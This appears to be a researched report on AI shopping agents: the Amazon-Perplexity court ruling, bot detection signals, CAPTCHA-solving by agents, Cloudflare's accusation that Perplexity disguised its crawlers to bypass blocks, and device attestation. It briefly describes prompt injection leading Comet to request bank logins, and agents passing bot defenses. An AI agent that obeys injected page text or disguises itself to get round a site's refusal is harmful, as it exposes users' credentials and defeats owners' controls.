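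The panel therefore had to decide whether Perplexity had used the assistant to get into Amazon's computers. *Van Buren* had described access as entering a computer system or a part of one. Smith held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions do not, "by themselves", amount to entry. He reasoned that the user entered and the assistant helped with specific acts once there. He didn't explain at length why choosing every click falls short of entry. He also left open whether, "on a different record or new facts", Perplexity might control the assistant enough to count as entering.

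*Power Ventures* was Amazon's best precedent. Smith wrote that the new case differed from it "in several respects" but explained only one, the earlier court's untested assumption that Power had accessed Facebook. *BrandTotal* favored Perplexity, but Smith didn't consider it a perfect match either, because Comet's assistant seemed to do more than passively collect data.

Because there was no close precedent, the rule of lenity mattered a good deal. Amazon's reading of the law could have made customers criminally liable for conspiring with or aiding Perplexity just because they asked its assistant to shop. Smith thought it unlikely that Congress had intended that. Even if Amazon's reading was reasonable, he wrote, it was novel and far from the law's purpose of preventing hacking.

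The panel is less convincing on the California law. That law also covers a person who causes a computer to be accessed, and its definition of access includes causing input to a computer. A company whose servers send an assistant instructions on what to click arguably does both. Smith accepted that the definition might be broader, but said the question was still who accessed the computer or caused the access, and that this was the user.

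Amazon also had weak evidence of harm. Its witnesses said that the assistant "may not select the best price" or delivery method. Smith found this rather abstract and doubted that it would hurt Amazon's reputation much, since customers had chosen to use the assistant and might blame the assistant instead. Perplexity argued that Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce the security risks. Only one of the risks in the expert's declaration involved a shopping site, and it wasn't Amazon. Smith concluded that an injunction would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

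The panel did not decide whether Perplexity had authorization or whether Amazon's costs counted as loss under the CFAA. If a court in another case finds that an AI company did access a platform's computers, the platform can still cite *Power Ventures* to argue that a cease-and-desist letter ended any permission.

### Three agents the court did not consider

The opinion covers one product on one record. How it would apply to the following three cases is inference.

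The first is an agent whose browser runs on the AI company's servers. Muse works this way, so Meta cannot say that its servers never contact the shop's. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, concludes that makers of agents should avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their tools visit.

Meta could reply that the customer is merely using a rented computer. Goldman mentions a copyright case that would support this argument, in which a court held that Cablevision's customers, not the company, made the recordings on its remote video recorder. He also mentions Ticketmaster's 2007 win against RMG, which would weaken it. RMG's software helped brokers buy scarce tickets and, as he understands the unclear facts, relayed their requests through internet addresses associated with RMG.

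A court applying the August ruling would probably find that Meta had accessed the shop's computers. The shop would then have to show that it had withdrawn permission, and Amazon has told Meta clearly enough that Muse is unwelcome. It is strange that the AI company's liability for hacking might depend on whether the browser ran on a laptop or in a data center, when the same customer could be ordering the same coffee from the same account.

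A second agent might reorder coffee every Monday without being asked again. If it runs in a browser on the user's computer, the fixed schedule probably changes little, because the user still chose the shop and the task. The argument weakens if the agent decides for itself that the coffee is running low, picks Amazon and places an order. In that case the user hasn't requested a specific act, and the company whose servers make those decisions has more of the control. Agents that work on a schedule also tend to run in the cloud, since people close their laptops, which brings back the problem of direct connections.

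In the third case, Amazon has personally banned the user. Suppose it closes a customer's account for abusing returns and tells the customer not to come back, but the customer opens another account and sends Comet to shop. By the panel's reasoning, the customer is the one accessing Amazon and no longer has permission. Product pages that anyone can read would remain open under *hiQ*, but the account and the checkout might not. Perplexity would face little legal risk unless it knew of the ban and helped the customer get around it.

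Amazon might instead tell its customers that they may shop but may not bring an agent. *Van Buren* left open whether a written policy like this can make access unauthorized. A court would probably hesitate to hold that it can because, as the panel reasoned in August, that could turn ordinary shoppers into criminals. But Goldman is right to ask where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users, since it protects the company by making them responsible for the access.

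### Who should control the tool

Amazon's strongest argument is that Perplexity disguised its agent. A shop that has to deal with fraud has good reason to want to know when software is operating a customer's account, and Kaba complained that Perplexity was evading Amazon's efforts to find out. The letter cites reports that Comet was vulnerable to phishing and to prompt injection, in which someone plants text on a page to make an agent follow their instructions. In one report, Comet read an obvious phishing email, opened the malicious site and asked the user for bank login details. The panel found Amazon's evidence about its own store thin, but it did not find that the assistant was safe.

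Kaba also objected that Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for data security. According to EFF, Comet keeps the password on the user's device, which partly answers the objection. But Perplexity could change how Comet works, and its terms would apparently still let it collect this data.

The argument about shopping quality is weaker. Kaba noted that Comet does not offer to add a product to a pending delivery, an option that can save time and packages. That is a fair criticism, but customers who mind the omission can stop using Comet.

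EFF and its allies, including Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argued that a company should not be liable for hacking just for making a tool that others use to visit a site. They warned that websites could otherwise forbid password managers and screen readers. They cited a similar threat from 2020, when Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to the developers of Friendly, a browser that let people customize how they used Facebook.

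They also argued that most of Amazon's pages are public, and that a public page doesn't become private because the person reading it has logged in. This is a good argument when an agent is browsing for headphones, but a weaker one when it is buying them, because the saved cards, order history and checkout are behind the login. The panel decided the case without ruling on this argument.

Their point about competition is stronger. An agent can compare many shops at once, and its user may buy from one of Amazon's rivals. Amazon launched its own agents in 2025. If the law let Amazon exclude other companies' agents as hackers, it would have a powerful way to protect both its store and its own AI products.

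The ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, were more worried about journalists and researchers. Their research often depends on volunteers who give a tool access to their own accounts, as Comet's users do, the institute explains in its summary of the brief. If the account holder's consent is not enough to authorize access, people who study what a platform shows its users could be prosecuted. The institute has separately proposed that Congress protect research that is in the public interest and respects privacy, which would solve this problem without deciding anything about shopping agents.

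The National Retail Federation, Airlines for America and two publishers' groups, the News/Media Alliance and Digital Content Next, also filed briefs. Smith lists them without discussing their arguments, but their members have their own reasons to care about the result. The panel's reasoning would also apply to an airline that wants to control where its fares appear. For a publisher, the screenshots may matter most. If a subscriber's assistant sends an article to an AI company's servers, the publisher may have a copyright claim, but it would struggle to bring a hacking claim against the company under this ruling.

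Amazon has since also compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). A delivery app advertises the restaurant's food to the public and takes the orders itself. An assistant in a customer's browser is more like a friend who collects the customer's takeaway, except that it serves millions of people.

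### What Amazon can still do

The Ninth Circuit panel interpreted two statutes, at an early stage of one case, and its decision binds only courts in that circuit. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) therefore goes too far in saying that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar". According to Wilson Sonsini, the ruling leaves open claims for trespass to chattels, for interfering with contracts and under the Copyright Act's ban on bypassing digital locks. The panel expressly declined to decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the body of law that covers civil wrongs such as trespass.

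Smith added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Amazon may also have a contract claim against Perplexity itself. Perplexity managed Amazon accounts for Buy with Pro, some of them Prime accounts, and presumably accepted Amazon's terms to get them. Amazon says Perplexity also promised to keep its agents out. hiQ lost to LinkedIn on a similar claim, so this one is a real risk for Perplexity.

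Amazon first tried to save the hacking claim by asking the full Ninth Circuit in August to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on September 10, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

The case returned to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. Amazon now accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that "its own servers contradicted", in Constantin's words. If Amazon means the statement that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, it is disputing the fact on which the August ruling depends. Smith limited the holding to the record before the panel, so proof that the record was wrong could reopen the question of who accessed the store. Constantin also reports that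 Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law.

The ruling doesn't require Amazon to let agents in. Amazon had already added rules to its robots.txt file in 2025 against several AI companies' bots, including the one ChatGPT uses to fetch live information, according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025). Those rules work only if the bots obey them, whereas Amazon's block on Muse, which began on the evening of September 20, doesn't depend on Muse's cooperation. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself, appeared to store customers' login details and bypassed the personalized parts of its shopping pages. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords, but that doesn't address the complaint about storing them.

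TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI. Amazon shut out Meta's Muse within days of its launch, without a court order, whereas ten months of litigation over Perplexity's Comet had not produced an order that took effect.

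## How websites detect automated visitors

Amazon says Muse didn't identify itself, so Amazon must have recognized it by other signs. In bot detection, a site collects many small signals about a visitor and infers from them whether software is in control. An agent's visit can share most of these signals with a person's, so every detector sometimes flags people and misses agents.

### One request, step by step

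A bot detection system can start with what a visitor declares in its request. The user-agent string may name a bot, and some agents now sign their requests, which makes the name much harder to fake. The other headers, the lines of information a browser sends with each request, may reveal an agent even if the user-agent string doesn't. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran six agents 30 times each on a test website. Requests from the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents always lacked the header that lists the user's preferred languages, which an ordinary browser sends.

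Websites also check the visitor's network address. Few people shop from a data center, so an address there counts against the visitor. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT Agent always connected from a data center, while agents on a user's own computer had that user's address. Some other cloud agents used household connections, so a household address is only weak evidence that the visitor is a person.

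Before a page loads, the visitor's software opens an encrypted connection. The software's first message lists the encryption methods it supports, and the list differs from program to program, so a site can use it as a fingerprint. ChatGPT Agent had a fingerprint that no other tool in the French study shared. A site can also detect a mismatch, such as a visitor that identifies itself as Chrome but opens the connection like a simple download tool.

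A script on the page can then read the browser's properties, including its screen size, fonts and time zone. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) found in tests that ChatGPT Agent consistently reported 13 processor cores and a single font, Calibri, a combination that hardly any personal computer has.

Once a visitor starts using the page, the system can track pointer movements, typing and scrolling. The agents that Wang and colleagues tested jumped the pointer straight to each button, while people moved it across the page. Some agents pasted their text, and those that typed left less than a hundredth of a second between keys. The agents also scrolled in jumps.

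If the visitor logs in, the shop can compare the visit with the account's past devices, addresses and orders. Detection companies also use history. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) found that an established consumer account strongly affected whether Google's reCAPTCHA accepted a browser.

The system combines these signals into a score. reCAPTCHA v3, for example, scores each session from 0 to 1 without showing the visitor a puzzle, and by default a site accepts 0.5 or more. Ousat and colleagues looked for four common detection services on the landing pages of 350,174 popular sites and found at least one on 35,786. Two thirds of those used reCAPTCHA v3. The real numbers must be higher, because many sites run these checks only on login or payment pages.

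Finally, depending on the score, the shop's rules allow the request, slow it down, challenge the visitor with a test, or refuse the request. Slowing a visitor down may be enough. In the French tests, Cloudflare's Turnstile check kept ChatGPT Agent on a verification page, without ever refusing it, until the agent abandoned the visit or tried something else.

### Why an agent in the user's browser is hard to spot

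A scraper on a rented server may have a data-center IP address, an unusual connection, very few fonts and no history with the shop. An agent in the customer's own browser, such as the one in Comet, uses the customer's IP address and login and the browser's own fonts and connection. In the French study, Claude's extension for Chrome produced the same three connection fingerprints as a person using that version of Chrome.

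The browser's properties help only a little more. Wang and colleagues found that three agents running on the same Mac, including Claude's extension, had identical browser fingerprints. Comet's fingerprint differed slightly because on Windows it reported a font the others did not. A detector can check for such quirks, but the next update may remove them.

The remaining signal is behavior, which takes time to observe. In the same study, a detector that used behavior alone kept improving for about three minutes, by which time most agents had finished their task. Adding the browser's properties cut this time to about one minute. A shop might therefore recognize an agent only after the agent has placed its order. Behavior can also make a person look automated, since a password manager fills in a field all at once and a blind customer may never move a pointer.

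Makers of automation tools can change many of these signals, and detection companies then look for others. Fayolle and colleagues found that modes advertised as stealthy often made agents easier to detect, partly because the altered details no longer matched one another. But Ousat and colleagues point out that sites face a lasting problem, because any sign of trust that ordinary people can easily acquire is also available to bot operators. This is one reason some platforms ask for proof from the device itself.

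### How false alarms limit blocking

When agents are rare, many of the visitors that even a good detector flags are people. Suppose a site has 10 million sessions a day, with 100,000 (1 percent) from agents and 9.9 million from people. A detector that catches 95 percent of agent sessions and wrongly flags 1 percent of human sessions would flag 95,000 agent sessions and 99,000 human ones, so only about 49 percent of its flags would be correct.

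If agents make up 10 percent of sessions, the same detector is right about 91 percent of the time because there are more agents to find, even though it is no better at telling them from people.

| Agents' share of sessions | Detector | Agents flagged | People flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 95,000 | 99,000 | 49% |
| 10% | Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 950,000 | 90,000 | 91% |
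| 1% | Catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 70,000 | 9,900 | 88% |

Between the first two rows, agents become ten times as common, but the number of people flagged by mistake only falls from 99,000 to 90,000 a day. If 3 percent of visits normally end in a $50 order, a shop that refused every flagged session in the first row would lose about $150,000 a day in sales to people. Keeping out 95,000 agents may not be worth that much, especially since some of them came to buy something.

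How aggressively a site can block therefore depends on how much harm a false alarm does. A bank may accept many false alarms on large transfers to new payees, because one theft can cost thousands of dollars and a customer blocked by mistake can phone the bank. A shop risks less by letting an agent read a product page, and a customer it blocks by mistake can shop elsewhere.

The last row of the table uses invented but plausible numbers to show a more cautious setting. The site wrongly blocks a tenth as many people, but it misses 30,000 agents a day. It could also challenge flagged visitors instead of blocking them, so that a person is delayed a few seconds but can still make the purchase. However, some people leave when they see a challenge, and challenges only work if agents can't pass them.

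### CAPTCHAs no longer stop every agent

In May 2025, agents were still bad at CAPTCHAs. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested them on 20 types of puzzle that people solved 93.3 percent of the time. OpenAI's o3 did best among the AI models but fell well short of people.

By early 2026 some agents could get past bot defenses. Fayolle and colleagues tested 12 tools, including six AI agents, on nine sites they had set up, each with a different defense or combination of defenses. The open-source agent OpenClaw passed all nine. So did Claude's Chrome extension with the Sonnet 4.5 model, but with Opus 4.5 it found the right place to click on the Prosopo CAPTCHA and failed to click it. Prosopo also stopped most of the other agents. These were 2025 models, so the results probably understate what agents can do now.

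Commercial services can get people past CAPTCHAs without an agent. Ousat and colleagues at Florida International University tested seven of them on the team's own sites. The services got past defenses that set explicit challenges 100 percent of the time, but averaged 23 percent against reCAPTCHA v3, which has no puzzle. The same team found that browser agents' success depended less on solving puzzles than on the browser and account they used. Once reCAPTCHA had classified a browser as trusted, different agents could use it with no measurable penalty.

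Test designers are also paying more attention to how a visitor solves a puzzle. In one part of *HLL* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, a correct answer counts only if the agent's interaction with the page passes further checks.

### How well detectors do in tests

Detectors built by academic researchers have scored nearly perfectly. Wang and colleagues, at the University of California, Davis, built a website with a flight-booking form, a shop and a forum. Seven agents completed 1,000 trials each, and 56 students provided 546 sessions. The researchers then trained software to tell the agents apart from people and from one another. They measured its performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses its targets or flags the wrong ones. The software scored 0.82 using browser properties alone, 0.999 using behavior alone, and 1 using both.

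On a task that wasn't in the detector's training data, the scores fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 for behavior alone and between 0.93 and 0.97 for the combination. Some of those errors may come from mistaking one agent for another, which matters less to a shop than mistaking a customer for an agent. Kang and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst also reported 100 percent accuracy for their detector, but they used their own test site and only 30 runs per agent.

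A large site can't use these results to estimate how many customers it would wrongly flag. Wang and colleagues kept a fifth of their sessions for testing, or about 109 human sessions. Even with no mistakes in 109 sessions, the actual false-alarm rate could be nearly 3 percent. On the site in the example above, that rate would mean wrongly flagging more than 250,000 people a day. The students were also much more alike than a shop's customers, and each contributed several sessions.

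Cloudflare's free AI-blocking tools did much worse in the same study. When Wang and colleagues turned them on, six of the seven agents still completed their tasks. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which appears in its directory of verified bots, so it probably recognized Manus because Manus identified itself. It also blocked some requests from the servers of other agents' makers, but this didn't stop those agents. The test did not cover Cloudflare's paid products, which may do better.

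### How many sites refuse agents

Refusals in robots.txt are the easiest to count, although bots can ignore them. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) covers the top million websites in August and September 2025. Of these, 10.6 percent disallowed GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, as did 25.2 percent of the top thousand. Of the full million, 6.5 percent disallowed ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when a user asks for something, and only 4 percent disallowed Google's search crawler. Site owners therefore seem to object most to training and less to software that visits for a user.

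Whether a site blocks automated browsers depends heavily on which company carries its traffic. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) describes using automated browsers to scan the 10,000 most popular sites. The blocking rate was 37 percent for sites on Cloudflare and 26 percent for those on its competitor Akamai, but between 0 and 16 percent for those on providers that don't turn bot detection on by default. Many site owners may be blocking automated browsers without having decided to. The scan used ordinary automation software, so it shows what a simple agent might face rather than how sites treat AI agents in particular.

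*Get In, Decide, Prove*, by de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), comes closest to counting the shops that refuse agents. The team works for Evolutionairy AI, which has a commercial interest in assessing merchants. On September 30, 2026, they sent two automated visitors that openly identified themselves, a simple program and a browser, to the home pages of 555 merchants. Neither could read the page at 105 sites, or 18.9 percent. The share was 8 percent for sports and venue sites, 29 percent for retailers and 43 percent for travel sites, though the sample included only 35 travel sites.

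Some of these failures were technical. At 76 sites, or 13.7 percent, both visitors met a challenge, a block or an error. The researchers sent no undeclared visitor for comparison, so they can't say whether the sites stopped these visitors because they declared themselves as bots or would have stopped any automated visitor. They also looked only at home pages, and a site that lets an agent read its home page may still block it at checkout.

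In a separate test of four large merchants, three blocked declared bots from the pages with their offers. An AI assistant in a person's ordinary browser, with the person approving each step, could read all three sites. Three sites are a very small sample, but the result fits the detection studies. Surveys of declared bots therefore probably overstate how often sites block agents like Comet.

### Cloudflare's defaults and the dispute with Perplexity

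Cloudflare's defaults matter most because more than 20 percent of web domains use its network. In July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers by default (*Towards an Agent-First Web*, 2026). Publishers wanted this because AI companies sent them few visitors relative to the number of pages their crawlers read. In Cloudflare's data from that summer, Google's crawler read about 14 pages for each visitor Google sent to a site, while OpenAI's read 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000. Cloudflare also sells bot detection, so its figures and complaints about bots should be treated with some caution.

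A month later, on August 4, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of getting around such blocks. Its staff had registered new websites that no search engine had indexed, told all bots to stay away in robots.txt, and blocked both of Perplexity's declared bots. When they asked Perplexity about the sites, it gave details of their content. Corral, Singhal and colleagues wrote in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bot, requests followed from software posing as Chrome on a Mac. They estimated 3 to 6 million such requests a day, on top of 20 to 25 million declared ones. In the same test, ChatGPT stopped at the block. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added rules against the hidden traffic.

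Perplexity replied in *Agents or Bots?* (2025) that these were users' requests, not crawling. The company wrote that its software fetched a page only when a user's question required it, and that it neither stored the page nor trained on it. It compared this to Google's user-triggered fetchers, which also ignore robots.txt. Perplexity accused Cloudflare of blaming it for traffic from BrowserBase, a company that rents out cloud browsers, and said it sent fewer than 45,000 requests a day through that service.

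Perplexity's reply casts some doubt on Cloudflare's traffic estimate, because disguised requests are difficult to attribute to a company and Cloudflare gave little detail about its method. But Perplexity didn't explain how it could describe pages on new sites that had blocked both of its declared bots. The comparison with Google doesn't help Perplexity either, because ignoring robots.txt is different from returning under another name after being blocked.

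Perplexity was probably right that this wasn't crawling in the usual sense, since even in Cloudflare's test somebody had typed a question first. The two companies disagreed about whether a user's request entitles software to read a page after the site has refused it access. Amazon and Perplexity later argued about a similar question in court.

Cloudflare has since started to treat agents separately from crawlers. In July 2026, Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* announced separate controls for search, training and agents. The agent category includes ChatGPT's page fetcher and browser agents such as Claude or Gemini operating Chrome. From September 15, Cloudflare would block training bots and agents by default on pages with advertisements, but only for domains new to its network. Lee and Becker reasoned that an advertisement signals that the owner wants a person to see the page. Owners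 can change the setting to block agents on every page or allow them everywhere, according to Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots*.

The July plan also threatened search engines' access to websites, because a site that refused training would have blocked the crawlers that Google, Apple and Microsoft use for both search and training. On September 15, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced an arrangement with the three companies that lets a site refuse training and still appear in search results.

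Lee and Becker want a web where honesty about what a bot does "earns you more access, not less". Cloudflare's new default could give honest agents less access to pages with advertisements, because Cloudflare can block only the agents it recognizes. An agent is easiest to recognize when it identifies itself, as Manus apparently did.

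## Remote attestation: proving that a device is approved

Bot detection relies on clues, most of which an agent's maker can change. Remote attestation is harder to fake. It gives a service a signed statement, rooted in hardware or in a vendor's servers, that a device or app is in an approved state. Software that imitates a person's typing still can't sign with the key inside a certified phone's chip without access to such a phone.

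### How the check works

Suppose a customer uses a bank's Android app to send $500 to somebody new. If the bank uses Google's Play Integrity API, the check has four steps:

1. The bank's server sends the app a nonce, a random number that it will use only once. The app passes the nonce to Google's software on the phone and requests a verdict.
2. Google checks the phone and the app. A key in the phone's protected hardware signs a report on how the phone started up, including whether it loaded a manufacturer's certified version of Android. Google also compares the bank's app with the version on Google Play.
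3. Google signs a verdict that contains the results, the time and the bank's nonce.
4. The bank's server verifies the verdict, checks that the nonce is the one it sent, and decides whether to make the transfer.

The nonce stops a thief from reusing an old verdict. For quicker checks, the app can instead send a hash, a short code calculated from the details of the transfer. If someone changes the payee on the way, the hash no longer matches the transfer. Checks with a hash take a few hundred milliseconds, while checks with a nonce take a few seconds, according to Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API*. Google advises services to choose from several responses, such as allowing an action with limits or asking for a CAPTCHA, rather than only accepting or refusing.

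The verdict contains a grade for the phone. By default, a phone passes if it is a genuine, certified Android device. On Android 13 and later, its bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, must also be locked so that nobody can load a different system. A service can ask for a stricter grade, strong integrity, which on those versions also requires a security update within the last year. Phones with unlocked bootloaders or uncertified systems can still get a weaker grade, basic integrity.

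Stricter grades exclude more customers. Google tightened the rules in May 2025. Its *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* estimates that strong verdicts fell by about 14.5 percent, mostly because ordinary phones lacked a recent update, while default verdicts fell by only about 0.4 percent. A bank that requires the strong grade will turn away many people who have done nothing unusual to their phones.

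Google decides which systems can get a favorable verdict, although it also points out that the API itself blocks nobody, because each developer chooses how to use the verdict.

### What the service and the vendor learn

Apple has two systems. App Attest, for iPhone apps, works much like Play Integrity, but Apple is involved less often. When a customer first sets up the bank's app, the app creates a key in the phone's secure hardware. Apple confirms that the device is genuine and that the key belongs to the bank's real app. After that, the app signs its requests with the key, and the bank verifies the signatures without contacting Apple.

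Private Access Tokens, which Apple introduced in 2022, bring attestation to websites through a protocol called Privacy Pass. When a site requests a token, Apple checks the device and its Apple account but doesn't learn which site made the request. Another company, such as Cloudflare, then issues the token using a blind signature, a technique for signing something without seeing it. The site can verify the signature but can't tell which device the token came from.

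| System | What the service learns | What the vendor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Play Integrity | Whether the phone is certified, the app is unmodified and the user got it from Google Play | Which app requested a verdict, on which phone and when |
| App Attest | That a request comes from its real app on a real Apple device, and from the same installation as before | That the app registered a key, but not what it signs later |
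| Private Access Tokens | That a trusted company vouched for the visitor | Which device wanted a token, but not for which site |

Besides the default verdict, Google offers an optional feature called device recall, which lets an app save three yes-or-no marks about a phone on Google's servers and read them again even after the owner resets the phone. Google offers it for catching repeat abusers, such as people who keep claiming a free trial. A platform that caught an agent using its app could presumably mark the phone too, and deleting the agent would not remove the mark.

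### What a valid verdict does not show

None of these systems shows who is using the device, or why. If an agent operates the bank's app through Android's accessibility service on its user's own phone, the default verdict is still good, because the phone is certified, the app is unmodified and the user installed it from Google Play. A thief holding an unlocked phone would get the same verdict. But a customer who uses the app by hand would fail if their phone ran GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android that Google has not certified.

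Attestation is an obstacle for an agent that runs the bank's app on a simulated phone in a data center, because a simulated phone normally fails the default check. A company offering such an agent to a million people might need racks of real phones. Attestation affects agents that visit websites from the cloud, as Muse does, only if the website uses it too, and most don't.

Google says abusers already get around the check by generating valid verdicts on real phones and supplying them to bots running elsewhere. It therefore offers to tell an app how many verdicts the app has requested on a phone in the last hour. According to Google's *Integrity verdicts*, more than 50 quick checks puts the phone in the highest of four activity levels. An agent that pays one person's bills would hardly ever reach that level, so the count helps against large-scale fraud but not against personal agents.

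### If "approved" came to mean "no automation running"

Attestation could still exclude agents if a device were approved only when it had no software that can control the phone. Google already offers most of what this would require. Developers can turn on a signal called app access risk, which reports whether other running apps could record the screen, draw over their app or control it. An agent that uses the accessibility service would normally count as "controlling".

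Google exempts accessibility services that have passed an extra review, so a bank can use the signal without shutting out blind customers who rely on a reviewed screen reader. The exemption removes one of the main obstacles to blocking agents on phones. It also gives Google a lot of influence over agents, because a general-purpose agent could qualify only if Google accepted it as an accessibility service.

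The signal covers what an app could do, so an idle agent that still has its permissions could trigger the warning while the user makes the transfer by hand. Google advises developers to challenge such users before a sensitive action and ask them to disable the other app, rather than refuse them outright. The Android Developers Blog (2025) describes ready-made prompts for this, including one that asks the user to close every app that poses an access risk, so someone with an agent would have to switch it off to use the bank.

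The signal is much more useful for blocking agents than for admitting some and refusing others. To protect privacy, Google doesn't tell the bank which app it detected. The bank learns only whether the app came from Google Play or the phone's maker, or from somewhere else. It could refuse agents from elsewhere and accept the rest, but it couldn't accept Meta's agent and refuse an unknown company's if both came from Google Play. A channel for approved agents therefore needs another way to identify them.

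Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, tried the signal early and praised it in Google's documentation. But a check inside a phone app can't stop an agent that uses the bank's website. The bank would have to go back to looking for clues that a visitor to the site is an agent, or move sensitive functions into the app.

### The 2023 proposal for the web

In 2023 Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have given websites a check similar to the one apps had. A page would request an attestation through the browser, which would get one signed by a trusted party such as the operating system's vendor. The site's server would then decide whether to trust the visitor. According to EFF, the proposal's creators said they only wanted to put the web on a level playing field with apps.

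Opponents thought the web should stay different from apps in this respect. Educated Guesswork's *The endpoint of Web Environment Integrity is a closed Web* names Mozilla, Brave and EFF among the critics. Anyone can write a browser that follows the published standards, and sites have traditionally had to deal with whatever browser a visitor chose. If large sites began to require an attestation, a new browser would need approval from one of a few vendors before it was useful.

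The critics also worried about people who modify pages. Some users block advertisements and trackers, while others have photosensitive epilepsy or poor contrast vision and reformat pages to read them safely. EFF argued that a site could refuse all of these users until they turned their tools off. Google's engineers said they did not mean to single out browsers or extensions. They also considered having browsers withhold the attestation from some visits at random, so that sites could not make it a condition of entry. This would have helped, but it would have made the check less useful against bots, which could claim to be among the exceptions.

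Google dropped the proposal in November 2023, and EFF credits public outrage.

### A QR code for suspicious visitors

Google returned to the idea in a different form on April 22, 2026, when it launched Cloud Fraud Defense, a successor to reCAPTCHA that is meant to assess people, bots and AI agents. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) presents it as a way to welcome useful agents while stopping fraud. A dashboard shows site owners how much of their traffic comes from agents, including agents that identify themselves with a cryptographic signature. Owners can write rules for different stages of a visit. In an example from heise online's *Instead of picture puzzles*, a verified shopping agent might be free to look up prices but face stricter rules when it tries to pay.

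A site can show a suspicious visitor a QR code in the browser. The visitor scans it with a phone, which runs a check in a protected part of its processor. On Android, the visitor then presses a button to confirm. Visitors already browsing on a phone get a button instead of the code. Google Cloud says that moving the check to a phone makes large attacks harder, because software and paid workers can sometimes get past picture and audio puzzles.

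A Google webinar page, *Introducing the Evolution of reCAPTCHA* (2026), goes further and claims, too strongly, that the QR check "completely blocks automated AI systems". If Comet runs into the code while shopping, its user can scan it with a phone and let the assistant carry on. An agent that controls the phone itself might be able to press the button, unless Google also checks for apps that can do so. Criminals who already keep racks of phones to produce Play Integrity verdicts could probably use them to pass this check too. Zhen makes the more modest and believable claim that the challenge should make automated fraud too expensive to be worthwhile.

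The code mainly requires users to supervise their personal agents. A user at the computer loses a few seconds, while a cloud agent that gets the same challenge at three in the morning has to wait until its user wakes up. Some shops may want that before a large payment, but it would defeat the purpose of an agent meant to work while its user is asleep.

### Who fails the check

Scanning the QR code requires a supported phone. An Android phone must have version 25.41.30 or later of Google Play services, Google's background software for apps. In May, Android Authority's *Google's next-gen reCAPTCHA system could spell trouble for de-Googled phones* (2026) reported that phones without it would fail by default whenever a site escalated to the QR code. Few people deliberately keep Google's software off their phones, but those phones otherwise work well. Someone without a smartphone has the same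 problem, even on an ordinary Windows computer.

The situation has since eased. In July, Google described the check as experimental and said users who couldn't complete it could choose a visual or audio challenge instead. Google Cloud's *Fraud Defense release notes* list the QR code as a preview feature from July 24. *Google wants you to prove you're human* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Google is also testing a check in which visitors make hand gestures in front of a webcam, again with the older puzzles as a fallback.

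These alternatives help people but weaken the check. Many agents can now pass visual challenges, so an agent shown a QR code could choose the puzzle instead. If Google removes the puzzles, the code will stop more agents but also more people. A site could offer other ways to pass, such as a call to customer service, but those cost money and frustrate customers.

### GrapheneOS's argument about competition

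GrapheneOS's developers argue that attestation protects Google's and Apple's control of the phone market more than it protects users. In *reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification is bringing the Play Integrity API to desktops*, they point out that Android has its own hardware attestation, separate from Play Integrity, which services can use to recognize other operating systems, including GrapheneOS. Google could accept GrapheneOS this way, but the developers say it certifies only systems whose makers license Google's software and follow its rules, such as including Chrome.

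They also complain that Play Integrity accepts phones that have gone ten years without a security patch. Google's documentation supports the general point, since the default grade doesn't require a recent update. A service that requires only this grade can tell that Google certified the phone, but not whether the phone is secure today. Google's best reply is that certified phones run predictable software that has passed hundreds of compatibility tests, and that a small company can't test every version of Android itself. That is a good reason to have certification, but it doesn't justify refusing an independent system that could pass an equally strict test.

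The claim that GrapheneOS is far more secure than the phones Google accepts comes from its developers, who have an obvious interest in making it. They acknowledge that the QR check currently works on GrapheneOS if the user installs Google Play in its sandbox, where Google's software gets no special privileges. The immediate lockout therefore mostly affects phones with no Google software. The developers object that Google could later demand the stricter hardware check.

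Play Integrity already causes problems for GrapheneOS users. According to Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026), owners reported this year that Volkswagen's app no longer let them control their cars. Volkswagen replied that the app relied on "certified Android standards". The wiki also reports that the Android app for the EU's digital identity wallet enforces Play Integrity. Paying by phone is difficult too. According to Keverenge's *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives* (2026), GrapheneOS has listed alternatives in Europe, Australia, Japan and Latin America, but North America, with about 35 percent of its users, still has few.

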